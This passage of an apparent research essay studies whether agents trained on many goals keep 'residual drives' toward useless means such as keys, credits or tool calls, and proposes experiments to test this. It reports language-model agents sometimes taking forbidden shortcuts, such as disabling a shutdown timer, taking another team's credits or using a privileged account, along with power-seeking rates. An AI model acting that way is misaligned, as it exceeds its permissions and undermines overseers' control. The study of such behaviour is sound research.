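The two agents agree only in the second row. The bottom row may be the most useful, because it shows the first agent underrating an unusually helpful key and the second overrating it. An experimenter who tested only goals for which the key is useless would miss this.

For an agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value, the procedure could go as follows:

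1. Choose mazes that contain both open and locked tiles, so that the key is useful under some goals and useless under others. For each maze and goal, subtract the estimated value of stepping towards the tile from that of stepping towards the key.
2. Use a planning program to calculate the true difference.
3. Average both over the training goals in each maze. If the two averages differ, the network is already wrong about the mean.
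4. Under held-out goals, plot the estimated deviation from the mean against the true one and fit a straight line. The slope is α. The height of the line where the true deviation is zero is the constant bonus.
5. Change the mean term, let the agent act on the altered values, and count how often it fetches useless and useful keys.

Mazes with no doors provide a further check. Fetching the key there wastes steps under every goal, so the correct mean is negative. If the network's mean is positive, the network overrates keys whatever the goal, and misunderstanding a particular goal can't explain that. The error might still come from misreading the layout, so the experimenter should check that the network's values respond to doors when the maze contains no key.

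The last step in the list needs care, because removing the whole mean also removes what the agent rightly knows about keys. In the illustration with α at 0.5:

| Goal | True advantage | Estimate | After removing the whole mean | After removing half the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training goal | +4 | +4 | +1 | +2.5 |
| Second training goal | +3 | +3 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Third training goal | +2 | +2 | −1 | +0.5 |
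| Held-out goal | −1 | +1 | −2 | −0.5 |

Removing the whole mean stops the useless gathering but also makes the agent leave behind a key that would save it two steps. Removing half of the mean makes the agent choose correctly under all four goals. In general, removing a share 1 − α of the mean turns a held-out estimate into α times the true advantage, which always has the right sign.

If the agent gathers less when gathering is useless but still gathers when it is useful, the inflated estimate was probably causing the detours. As a control, the experimenter can subtract the mean term taken from a different maze, which should disrupt the agent without specifically reducing useless gathering. But even a successful correction doesn't show which kind of error inflated the estimate, because subtracting 1.5 would also stop an agent with a constant bonus of 2 from fetching the key under the held-out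 goal in the table. The slope and height of the fitted line are better evidence of the kind of error. The experimenter should also test the correction on a second group of held-out goals, since a correction fitted to the first group will appear to work on that group.

Shrinkage could count as a residual drive under the behavioural definition, provided the agent can tell that the keys are useless. But shrinkage and a constant bonus suggest different remedies. Training on a wider variety of goals should bring α closer to 1, whereas a constant bonus would persist until it lowered the agent's reward in training.

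### Networks that make the split easier

The experimenter can calculate the mean term of any goal-conditioned value network by running it on every training goal and averaging the outputs. Changing what produces the mean term inside the network is easier if the design already keeps goals separate from actions.

Hong, Yang and Agrawal (2022), in *Bilinear Value Networks*, compared three designs. In the usual, monolithic design, a single network takes in the state, action and goal. The second design multiplies f(s, a), which never receives the goal, by φ(g), which receives only the goal. It is easy to analyse but too inflexible for complicated tasks, because φ(g) can't adjust to the agent's state. Their own design replaces φ(g) with φ(s, g).

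On simulated robot tasks, they trained on goals in one half of the space and then continued training on goals in the other half. Their design adapted faster than the monolithic network. It still adapted faster when they froze f and trained only φ, but its performance then levelled off below that of the version in which both could change. They conclude that the network had not fully separated the two. f may therefore have adapted to the training goals even though it never received one as input, so an experimenter looking for drives can't assume that everything specific to a goal is in φ.

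The separate parts also have no fixed scale. Doubling f and halving φ leaves every value unchanged, so the size of the numbers in either list means nothing by itself. The product of f with the average φ is unaffected by this rescaling.

Borsa and colleagues' universal successor features separate the goal a policy pursues, z, from the goal used to score the results, w. Their network estimates value as ψ(s, a, z) · w, whereas an ordinary universal value network uses one goal input for both. By holding z fixed and varying w, an experimenter can check whether the network overestimates the value of fetching a key or merely has a policy that fetches too many keys.

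In *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018) remove the need to choose features by hand by using the rewards of the training tasks as features. Each successor feature is then the value of a policy on one training task, and averaging a policy's successor features gives its mean term. Barreto and colleagues also show that performance degrades gradually when a new goal isn't an exact mixture of the training goals. But an agent can still fail on a new goal that the training rewards cover. If every training task only penalised objects, standing still would be the best policy for all of them, and combining those policies wouldn't help an agent that later had to collect something.

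In all these designs, the goal affects behaviour through estimated values. Capone, Falorsi and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Policy–Value Decomposition for Rapid Adaptation*, use the same goal coefficients G for both the values and the policy:

Q(s, a, g) = Σₖ Gₖ(s, g) φₖ(s, a)

μ(s, g) = Σₖ Gₖ(s, g) Yₖ(s)

Here μ is the agent's action, and each Yₖ is a basic pattern of movement. A simulated four-legged robot trained to walk in eight directions could walk in new directions without further training, with only a limited loss of performance.

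| Design | Estimated value | How to find the mean term |
|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | Q(s, a, g) | Average the outputs over the training goals |
| Separate goal part | f(s, a) · φ(g) | Average φ once, for all states |
| Hong and colleagues | f(s, a) · φ(s, g) | Average φ in each state |
| Borsa and colleagues | ψ(s, a, z) · w | Hold z fixed and average w |
| Capone and colleagues | Σₖ Gₖ(s, g) φₖ(s, a) | Average G in each state |

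The last design is attractive because changing the average G alters the robot's behaviour as well as its value estimates. But the change could have side effects. When Capone and colleagues changed the size of the coefficients, the robot's speed changed too, although training had specified only direction. Walking in different directions also requires nothing like a key, except perhaps balance. A first maze experiment could usefully compare a monolithic network with Hong and colleagues' design. If both show the same constant bonus, it is unlikely to be a product of either architecture.

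### When the actor and the critic disagree

The procedure above assumes that the agent acts on its value estimates, but many agents don't. In actor–critic methods, an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates values. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the critic "a learned measuring instrument". During training, it indicates whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, and the optimiser adjusts the actor accordingly. Once training stops, the actor can choose actions without the critic, so an experimenter could delete the critic from a frozen maze agent without changing how many keys the agent fetches.

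Langosco and colleagues found that an agent's actor and critic can learn different things. They used PPO, an actor–critic method, to train agents on coin game levels where the coin always lay next to a wall at the right-hand end. They then compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. When they checked which parts of the image affected the estimate, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin.

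To test whether the agent wanted to reach the wall, as these estimates might suggest, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. An agent that wanted to be at the wall should have stopped there or come back after passing through. All 114 times that the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and continued to the right, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The critic had learned to value being at the wall and the actor had learned to move right, but neither had learned to value the coin.

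The mismatch makes sense because the actor and critic have to learn different things. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) illustrates this with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. To act perfectly, the actor only needs to distinguish parts to accept from parts to reject, but the critic has to predict future reward, which also depends on what else is on the line.

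They then gave PPO agents separate actor and critic networks and measured what information each retained. Compared with a shared network, the critic held 35% more information about which training level the agent was in, and the actor held 20% less. If a maze agent is similar, its critic may partly be recognising familiar mazes, which would make its value estimates unreliable in new ones.

A critic's high estimate for holding a useless key is therefore weak evidence of a residual drive, because the actor may walk past the key regardless. The opposite error is just as possible, since the actor could have a habit of fetching keys that doesn't show up in the critic's estimates. The critic's estimates could also be accurate given a bad habit, because an agent that will fetch the key whatever happens is better off on a square near it.

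For these agents, the experimenter should apply the split to the actor's preferences, such as the logarithm of the ratio between its probability of stepping towards the key and its probability of stepping towards the tile. These preferences aren't measured in steps or reward, so an exact planner can't supply values they should match. The experimenter can still test whether the preference for the key changes with the goal as the true advantage does, and whether reducing the mean preference reduces useless gathering.

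The critic can still help show how a drive develops. Garcin and colleagues found that a separate critic influences exploration and which experiences the agent collects during training, and that it tends to bias the actor's updates in ways that make the critic's predictions easier to learn. A critic that overrated keys early on could therefore help establish a habit in the actor and later correct its own estimate. To test this, the experimenter could save both components at intervals, compare their preferences for useless keys over time, and repeat the training with the constant bonus removed from the critic's estimates.

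## Comparing training regimes

Tests on a finished agent can reveal a residual drive, but not which part of its training produced it. To find that out, an experimenter has to train many agents under different regimes. The features of training that matter most here are the number of goals and the useful share, which determines how much an agent loses by fetching every key.

### Nine regimes

A simple design crosses three numbers of training goals (1, 8 and 64) with three useful shares (100%, 90% and 50%). Agents from all nine regimes then take the same tests under the same held-out goals.

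Within a regime, the key should be useful in the same share of mazes for every goal. If that share is 90%, each goal lies behind a locked door in nine mazes out of ten and in the open in the tenth. Making the key useless for a tenth of the goals and useful for the rest would be worse, because this can't be done with a single goal, and an agent with many goals might just learn which of them never need a key.

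An agent trained on only one goal can ignore its goal input, so it would have no reason to learn to pursue held-out goals when given them. To fix this, every agent could spend part of its training in mazes without keys, pursuing the same 100 additional goals. Some of these mazes should have locked doors that the agent has to walk around, so that it learns to notice doors. The regimes then differ in how many goals the agent has pursued in mazes with keys. Neither part of training includes the held-out goals.

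If total training is equal, each goal gets less practice as the number of goals grows. For example, an agent trained for 64 million episodes in mazes with keys can spend them all on one goal or spend a million on each of 64 goals. Regimes with different numbers of goals therefore can't match in both total training and practice per goal. Matching the total is better because it also fixes how many useless keys an agent encounters. If 90% of the keys are useful, an agent encounters 6.4 million useless ones, however many goals it has.

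The length of training could change the result in either direction. In one of the mazes in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, agents for which only one level in a thousand was revealing gradually stopped pursuing the wrong target, but only after 200 million steps. But Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) describe in *Bad Habits* how an agent that has settled on a policy keeps experiencing the same situations and can then pick up habits that work only along its usual paths.

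Final competence should be equal too, since an agent that still gets lost may pick up keys by accident. But matching agents by their score on all training tasks can hide the effect being tested. In the 50% regimes, only agents that leave useless keys alone can score well, whereas in the 100% regimes an agent that fetches every key can get a perfect score. The experimenter should therefore match competence in mazes without a key and in mazes where the key is useful. If agents in some regimes take longer to become competent, they can be compared twice, once after equal training and once at equal competence.

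Each regime needs many agents, because the random seed alone can change what an agent prefers. Suppose excess gathering varies between agents in the same regime with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two regimes is then about 9 points with 10 agents per regime and 4 points with 50. Training 50 agents per regime, or 450 in total, is feasible in small mazes. A run of 400 million steps in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* took about an hour on one A100 graphics processor.

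### Reading the results

The invented figures below show three patterns that the experiment could produce. Each number is the average excess gathering under held-out goals, in percentage points, when the useless key adds six steps.

| Pattern | Training goals | Useful share 100% | Useful share 90% | Useful share 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the number of goals matters | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| | 8 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
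| | 64 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Only the useful share matters | 1 | 40 | 15 | 0 |
| | 8 | 40 | 15 | 0 |
| | 64 | 40 | 15 | 0 |
| The two interact | 1 | 20 | 20 | 14 |
| | 8 | 30 | 16 | 8 |
| | 64 | 45 | 9 | 0 |

If only the number of goals matters, and gathering rises with it, that strongly supports Ngo's prediction that training on many goals turns useful means into final goals. The 50% column would be the most striking evidence, because those agents lost a lot of reward in training whenever they fetched a useless key. If they learned to stop under their training goals but not under new ones, they have a drive to gather keys, with narrow exceptions. If gathering instead fell from 40 to 5 as goals were added, training on a variety of goals would itself remedy the problem.

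If only the useful share matters, the results support shared competence. Agents learn to leave keys alone to the extent that training penalises them for fetching useless ones, and they continue to do so when given new goals. The 40 points in the left-hand column would still be a problem, but the problem is just as large for an agent with one goal, so it would be ordinary goal misgeneralization, unrelated to the key being useful for many goals.

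In the third pattern, each prediction holds under some conditions. When the key is always useful, adding goals strengthens the tendency to gather, as Ngo's prediction implies. When training includes useless keys, adding goals weakens that tendency, perhaps because an agent that has seen exceptions under 64 goals is more likely to learn a general rule. The average over the three useful shares is 18 points for every number of goals, so an experimenter who looked only at the averages would conclude that the number of goals makes no difference.

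The table also shows that adding goals without controlling the useful share mixes two effects. Suppose training starts with one goal that always needs the key, and the experimenter adds 63 more, of which 31 need it. The useful share falls from 100% to 50%, a move from the top left of a pattern to the bottom right. The added goals that need the key may strengthen the drive, because the key now leads to reward under more goals. The others make indiscriminate gathering more wasteful, which should weaken the drive. Excess gathering falls from 40 to 0 in the second pattern and from 20 to 0 in the third. These results look similar, although adding goals has no effect of its own in the second pattern and, at a useful share of 100%, increases excess gathering in the third. The two effects could also cancel out, leaving no visible change.

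### How much variety is enough?

No published experiment seems to have crossed the two factors. In the closest experiments, researchers trained agents on a single goal and varied how often training separated that goal from a proxy, something that usually went with it.

Langosco and colleagues compared training regimes in their coin game by training a series of agents that differed in the share of levels with a randomly placed coin. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels made agents miss it much less often, and larger shares reduced misses further. They counted deaths and getting stuck separately, so the improvement wasn't just better play. They also calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible and the agent could touch it only by accident. Even agents that had always found the coin at the end of the level in training missed it somewhat less often than that,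 so they had not learned to ignore it completely.

The size of the separation matters as well as its frequency. In a maze version, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner and varied the region's size. When the region was small, going to the corner often missed the cheese but brought the agent close to it. Agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. Likewise, an agent may learn very little from a useless key two steps from its route, however often such a key appears.

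*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* covers a wider range of shares of separating levels, from one in 100,000 to one in ten, as well as training sets with no separating levels and with only separating levels. In its version of Keys and Chests, separating levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, while the other levels have 3 keys and 10 chests. The mouse can open at most three chests in both kinds of level, which makes scores easier to compare.

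Ordinary training needed roughly 10% separating levels. With fewer, agents still scored well when keys were scarce but carried more keys in the test levels, which suggests that they were over-gathering keys rather than generally incompetent. At the opposite extreme, agents trained only on levels with plentiful keys did worse when keys were scarce.

The required share was also about 10% in a maze where the cheese was usually in a corner, but only about 1% in one where it was usually on a dish. The share required in the dish maze depended on how conspicuous the dish was. The researchers had encoded the dish's position six times in the agent's input to encourage agents to follow the dish. When they encoded it once, agents usually learned to go for the cheese even if separating levels were very rare. So there is probably no single useful share below which drives disappear.

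These results correspond roughly to the one-goal row of the crossed design. They suggest that much of the change happens between useful shares of 100% and 90%, so an experimenter with enough computing power should add a column at 99%. They provide no evidence on whether adding goals raises or lowers the required share.

### Letting an adversary choose the levels

The main proposal in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* is a way to make rare levels count for more. It starts from regret, which is how far a policy π falls short of the best possible average score on a level θ:

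G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Ordinary training maximises the average score over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax-regret training is meant to minimise the policy's largest regret on any level. A program called the adversary searches for levels where the agent's regret is high. The agent trains on those until its regret falls, and the adversary searches again. If the mouse chases surplus keys, the adversary should supply more levels with surplus keys.

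If scores lie between 0 and 1 and a share α of training levels separates the true goal from a proxy, an agent that follows the proxy loses at most 1 on those levels and nothing on the others. Its average score is therefore within α of the best possible. Training on average score that stops once the agent is within ε of the best may stop at this agent if α is no larger than ε. Under minimax regret, the rarity of a level doesn't matter. When the agent can see the whole level, some policy has zero regret on every level, so an agent within ε of the minimax optimum can't lose more than ε on any level.

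This guarantee limits how much reward an agent loses, but an agent can meet it and still have a drive. With a discount factor of 0.999, a two-step detour reduces the reward by only 0.2%. If no level can make the detour reduce it further, the adversary gains little by selecting levels with useless keys, and the drive could survive. The method should work best against drives that usually lose the agent little reward but can lose it much more in some levels, such as a maze with ten distant surplus keys.

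The experiments compared two kinds of adversary. One keeps a collection of the levels with the highest estimated regret and replays them. The other, called ACCEL, also makes small changes to those levels to create similar ones. Both need an estimate of the best possible score. In one version, a program calculated this score exactly. For Keys and Chests, it did so by checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests. The other version used the best score the agent had ever achieved on the level instead.

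With exact scores, ACCEL produced agents that pursued the right goal in all three environments, even when only one in 100,000 training levels was a separating one. In most cases, the adversaries selected separating levels far more often than they occurred in the original mix.

The method failed in Keys and Chests when ACCEL had to estimate the best score from experience, and agents did worse than under ordinary training. When chests are scarce, an agent rarely opens all three by chance, so its best score so far is often well below the best possible score. The adversary then underestimates regret on levels where the true regret is large, and passes them over. This is a problem for using the method against residual drives, because Keys and Chests is the only one of the three environments with a means to gather.

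An adversary also can't replay levels it has never seen. When the original mix had no separating levels, standard ACCEL didn't help, because its changes never turned an ordinary level into a separating one. A version that could change the numbers of keys and chests did find separating levels. The experimenter must therefore choose a set of possible levels that includes some where the means is useless, but doesn't have to identify them.

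Another shortcut is to train on the levels where the agent scores lowest. When the researchers tried this in the corner maze, the adversary filled about 80% of its collection with levels where the mouse couldn't reach the cheese. Regret is zero on those levels because no policy could do better.

An adversary would interfere with the crossed design because it changes the useful share during training, so it belongs in a follow-up experiment. If agents from the 99% column gather useless keys, the experimenter could retrain them with an adversary and check whether they stop under held-out goals as well.

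### One goal after another

Brown and Young trained agents on one goal and then another, rather than on a mix of goals. They trained 12 agents for 3 million steps each, one for every combination of three colours and four shapes. They then trained copies of these agents further, each on one of eight goals. This added 96 agents, so their main analysis covered 108.

Each agent then had 100 attempts at each of 276 pairs of objects, some with a colour or shape that had never been part of a goal. For every agent, Brown and Young fitted a score to each object such that

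P(agent picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties. This shows that an agent's choices are consistent with one another, but not that they can be predicted from its training. Brown and Young built a separate model to predict choices from training, and it was right 79.0% of the time. A version that used only the last training goal was right 71.7% of the time, so earlier training also affected the agent's preferences.

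They checked this directly by comparing agents whose first goal had a certain feature, such as being blue, with agents whose first goal had a different feature. Both groups then trained on the same second goal, which wasn't blue. After this second stage, the agents whose first goal was blue still valued blue much more than the other agents did.

Their model suggests why. Every colour and shape has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its colour's value and its shape's value. Training on a goal raises the values of that goal's features until the object reaches a fixed target. Suppose the target is 2, all values start at 0 and all features are equally easy to learn.

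| Training | Blue | Diamond | Red | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue diamond | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red diamond | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the middle row, the agent values a blue diamond as much as before, because nothing in the second stage reduced that value. In the bottom row, the red diamond is already worth 1 when the second stage begins, so its value has to rise by only 1. The shared diamond shape becomes more valuable, and red gains half as much value as it would have in training from scratch.

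If the value of a key behaved like this, a means that served many goals in turn could keep its value long after the last goal that required it. But these goals were objects to reach, not means, and the agents learned them one at a time with no goal input. Each training sequence also had only one random seed, although the many similar sequences partly make up for that.

In the model, when a second, worthless object is present during training, each update also lowers the value of that object's features. So an agent should keep an old preference for keys if it never meets them again, but lose it if it keeps meeting them and gains nothing from them. The reductions get smaller as the preference fades, because their size depends on how often the agent still goes for the keys.

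### The extinction test

An experimenter can measure how quickly a drive fades by training a finished agent further in mazes where the key is always useless. Every goal is in the open, and reaching the key requires a detour. At regular intervals, the experimenter freezes a copy of the agent and measures its excess gathering under held-out goals. The half-life of the excess is the number of episodes it takes to fall by half.

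An extinction test measures how readily the agent changes. The tests with frozen weights instead check whether an old habit persists, as do the revaluation experiments on animals that *Predictive representations* describes.

An agent from a 100% regime may fetch useless keys only because it never had a chance to learn that keys can be useless. In that case, it might stop almost at once, as Balleine's full rats did once the lever delivered food again. A long half-life would suggest a more entrenched tendency, but the half-life also depends on the learning rate and on how much reward the agent loses by taking the detour. To help interpret the half-life, the experimenter could train extra agents with a real bonus for picking up keys, remove the bonus when the extinction test starts, and compare how fast key-fetching declines in each group.

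Prasad (2026), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran something close to that control. Prasad changed the rewards of agents in small grid worlds to produce behaviour resembling psychological disorders, with ten random seeds for each setting. Some agents got a bonus for standing on a "drug" tile, and at the highest setting they spent 76% of their time there. Others got a shock on a tile along the shortest route, and they took a longer route to avoid it. Prasad then removed the changes and continued training. Agents lost their attraction to the drug tile, but they kept avoiding the shock tile until Prasad gradually exposed them to it again.

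The likely reason is that an agent has to visit a tile to learn that its reward has changed. Agents that had learned to seek the drug tile went there and received no reward, while those that had learned to avoid the shock tile stayed away and never learned that the shock was gone.

By this reasoning, useless gathering should fade fairly easily, because the agent makes the detour and gains nothing. A tendency to keep options open could be much harder to remove. An agent that always takes the long gallery instead of the quick door that locks behind it never experiences using the door without losing anything. The experimenter may have to block the gallery in some episodes. However, Prasad built these tendencies into the reward function, so drives that arise from training on many goals might fade differently.

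Even gathering may fade only partly. The learner that keeps a single value V for the key across all its goals starts with V at 4.5 steps after training at a useful share of 90%. Each useless trip lowers V by 1%, and the learner makes the trip only if V is greater than the number of steps it adds. If the key adds four steps, the learner stops fetching it after 12 trips, when V has just dropped below 4. After that it learns nothing more about keys, so it will still fetch a key that adds only two steps. If the key added two steps throughout, the learner would stop after 81 trips. Extinction training should therefore use short detours as well as long ones, and the tests afterwards should include detours of several lengths.

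In the crossed design, the half-life can also help separate how persistent a drive is from how strong it is at first. Suppose agents with 1 and 64 training goals gather equally often at the start, but the agents with 64 goals take three times as long to stop. The number of goals would then have made the drive more persistent without making it stronger at first. Varying how long agents train before extinction begins would also be useful. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) does this with an artificial agent that chooses between pressing a lever and leisure. Pressing earns a reward half the time for between 100 and 2,000 trials, then never does for another 750, and the paper measures how often the agent still presses at the end.

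A drive that has faded may not be gone, just as fear that animals have unlearned can return. *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference* (2022) discusses this problem. The experimenter can check for it by returning the agent to a few mazes with locked doors, where fetching the key is useful again, and then repeating the test with useless keys. If gathering returns to its old level much faster than it first developed, extinction had suppressed the drive without removing it.

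## Measuring the same thing in language-model agents

A language-model agent receives its goal and a description of its surroundings as text, and it acts by writing commands to, say, open a file or move one square left. An experimenter can still offer the agent something that is usually useful, make it useless for the current goal, and see whether the agent pursues it anyway. But the experimenter no longer controls what the agent learned before the test.

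### What changes

Goals written as sentences are easy to invent, but it is hard to know whether they are new to the agent. An experimenter can keep "reach the blue tile" out of a maze agent's training, whereas a language model has probably read many similar instructions. The wording can also influence the result. For example, a prompt that explains how keys work suggests to the model that keys matter.

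A language model first learns to predict text, in which adventurers pick up keys and people save money. It may therefore pick up a useless key because characters in stories pick up keys, even if reinforcement learning never rewarded it for gathering anything. This behaviour could still count as a residual drive under the behavioural definition, but it would not be evidence that training on many goals turns means into ends.

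Companies rarely publish the tasks they use for reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't calculate the useful share of money, computing time or web searches. They also often can't tell whether extra steps ever lowered the agent's reward. If extra steps carried no penalty, that alone may explain why an agent runs needless commands.

### Rebuilding the useless-resource test

Suppose an agent on a small computer system has to correct a date in a report. One of its tools lets it claim extra computing credits, which it needs for large jobs but not for this one. Claiming them takes three commands, and under the rules in the prompt, the agent loses a point for every command. Stating this penalty makes up for not knowing how much training penalized extra steps.

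The neutral object becomes another sequence of three commands, such as recording a favourite colour. The experimenter can check that the agent knows the credits are useless here by asking it in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the question doesn't affect its choice. The experimenter should also give the agent a large job to confirm that it claims credits when it needs them.

Two more comparisons help show where any useless gathering comes from. The first replaces the word "credits" with an invented word, such as "velts", which the instructions define as the thing that pays for large jobs. The second runs the whole test on the same model before and after reinforcement learning. The invented figures below show excess gathering, in percentage points, for a task that needs no credits.

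| Source of the gathering | Credits, before | Credits, after | Velts, before | Velts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associations from text | 15 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| A general drive that formed in reinforcement learning | 2 | 15 | 2 | 13 |
| An association with the word that reinforcement learning strengthened | 5 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

The bottom row is the hardest to interpret because the agent might have a real drive to hold credits but not recognise velts as the same kind of thing. That explanation becomes less likely if the agent readily claims velts for large jobs.

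### Keys in a text gridworld

The gridworld experiment by Arghal and colleagues comes close to the first part of this test, but uses keys instead of credits. They showed GPT-OSS-20B the whole maze and asked it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, choosing one move at a time. In pilot runs with parts of the maze hidden, even GPT-5.1-Thinking backtracked needlessly and headed for known dead ends, which would have made useless detours hard to interpret.

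They used three kinds of maze, with about 100 runs in each:

| Maze | Runs that reached the goal | Runs that picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way | 100% | 100% |
| No door, so the key is useless | 98.9% | 17.0% |
| Two equally short paths, with a useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |

The top row shows that the model can use a key when it needs one. In the maze with the useless key, 97.2% of the model's moves were optimal, and 75% of the non-optimal moves went towards the key. This may not show a strong pull towards the key, because the model made few mistakes and there was no neutral object for comparison. In a maze with few corridors, many wrong moves may also lead towards the key by chance.

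In the maze with two paths, the model can pick up the key without a detour. If it had no preference between the paths, it should pick up the key about half the time, and with 100 independent runs, a rate of 67.3% would be more than three standard errors above that. But the model may have preferred that path for a reason unrelated to the key. Arghal and colleagues ran the same maze without the key as a control, but they don't report how often the model took each path in that version. Some pickups may also have come from wandering, since more than a quarter of the runs never reached the goal.

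If we take the figures at face value, the model picked up a useless key in 67.3% of runs when this required no detour and in 17% when it generally did. This would fit a mild preference for gathering keys when doing so takes little effort, although the two rates come from different mazes.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model's training left it with associations that compete with the goal in the prompt, such as the link between keys and progress in games. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and the prompt might also explain the behavior. They described keys and doors in detail even when the maze had no door, and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door. The model also ran at low reasoning effort, so it may sometimes have followed that instruction without checking for a door.

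Renaming the key would test the first explanation, and removing the instructions about doors would test the second. Neither change would show the effect of reinforcement learning, because the experiment used only the finished model.

### A useful shortcut and a useless one

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on office-like tasks in a computer terminal. In one task, a team is about to run out of cloud credits. The agent can scale down the team's services and request an extension, or take credits from another team. Other tasks offer shortcuts such as disabling a shutdown timer or submitting a job under a more privileged account.

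Each of the seven tasks had eight variants, and each model ran every variant three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The agent took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those.

The most relevant comparison is between two variants in which the rules allowed the shortcut. The shortcut helped with the task in only one of them. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report only differences for these variants, but the rates can be calculated from them. Each variant had 210 runs. In the baseline, where the shortcut was useful but forbidden, agents took it in 4 runs. Allowing it raised the rate by 6.2 percentage points, from 4 runs to 17. Making it useless but still allowed then lowered the rate by 7.6 points, from 17 runs to 1.

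| Variant | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Useful but forbidden | 4 | 1.9% |
| Useful and allowed | 17 | 8.1% |
| Useless and allowed | 1 | 0.5% |
| Forbidden, with the official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

Whether the agents took the shortcut depended on how useful it was, as shared competence predicts. Their written comments also support this explanation. A review of the 86 cases, done mainly by other language models, confirmed that in 83 the agent took the shortcut to get the task done. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official route first.

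One case in 210 runs suggests little or no general drive to take these particular shortcuts. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would be about 0.1% to 2.6%. The lack of a neutral object matters less here than in the key experiment, because a comparison with one could only lower a rate already close to zero.

Even so, the low rate doesn't show that the models have no residual drives. The scoring looked for one designated shortcut per task, so an agent that collected files or ran searches it didn't need would not have counted. Most of the shortcuts also involved other people's money or safety controls, which developers train models to treat with care, so a model could have a drive to gather resources and still leave these alone. Permission wasn't always clear either. In one published run from a variant that allowed the shortcut, a coworker's note still described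 the shutdown controls as off limits.

Agents also had little reason to take the useful shortcut. The official route stayed open in both variants, and agents succeeded by that route in 95.7% of valid runs across all the variants where it was open. The comparison would be more sensitive if agents usually took the useful shortcut, because they would then have a habit that could carry over to the useless case.

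*SysAdmin* (Azarm, 2026) found similarly low rates with a different design. Seven frontier models acted as system administrators across 2,800 tasks, and corrected estimates of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5% per model. When the prompt explicitly called for power-seeking, the scoring detected it every time. This positive control shows that the scoring catches obvious cases, but a residual drive would probably be much subtler. A better control for the credits test would be a copy of the model trained with a small bonus for claiming credits.

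### Searches and calculations the agent doesn't need

Tool use is a more natural place to look for drives in language-model agents, because agents use tools constantly and needless use seems harmless. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, which typically call for a web search, and 500 maths problems, which typically don't. Searching was therefore useful for about half of the training tasks.

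In some training runs they also added an irrelevant tag to every factual question, such as a label that looked like a reference to a web index. They then tested the model on maths problems with and without the tag. The table shows how often the model searched.

| Model | Harder maths, with tag | Harder maths, no tag | School maths, with tag | School maths, no tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
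| Trained without the tag | 2.1% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Trained with the tag | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| Trained with the tag and a penalty for needless calls | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Training without the tag increased useless searching only slightly. In the earlier calculation, the pressure to tell tasks apart was c(1 − p), where c is the reward lost to a wasted detour. Here the reward depended only on the final answer, so c was close to zero and training put almost no pressure on the model to avoid useless searches. It mostly avoided them anyway, probably because it had already learned that maths problems don't need one. Unlike a maze agent, which has to learn such distinctions from reward alone, a language model can have learned them before this training starts.

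Training with the tag weakened that distinction, but only when the tag was present. The model had learned a wrong rule about when to search, not a drive to search regardless of the task. An experimenter who included such a tag in every test prompt could easily confuse the two, so tests should vary the prompt format as well as the goal.

The tag's appearance also mattered. When Yang and colleagues attached tags that suggested computer code to the factual questions, useless searches rose by at most 3.5 points. Associations learned from text therefore seem to affect which habits reinforcement learning can instil. The effect also depended on the model learning to use the tool. Code-like tags produced little needless use of the Python interpreter on the maths problems, which the model had barely improved at during training.

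Needless calls can increase much more when the tool is useful throughout training. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) trained models on maths problems with a Python interpreter and rewarded only correct answers. On competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 rounds of tool calls per problem to 6.8. They then continued training with a small penalty of 0.05 for each call. This cut calls on school maths from 2.2 per problem to 0.3 while accuracy stayed at about 92%, so most of the earlier calls had been unnecessary.

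This resembles the prediction that an unconditional habit will persist when the means is nearly always useful and takes little effort. But many of the calls may have been mistakes. Zeng and colleagues found that models often misjudge what they can do alone. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it could usually solve without tools. An agent that wrongly believes it needs a calculator can't tell that the calculator is useless, so it doesn't meet the second condition for a residual drive.

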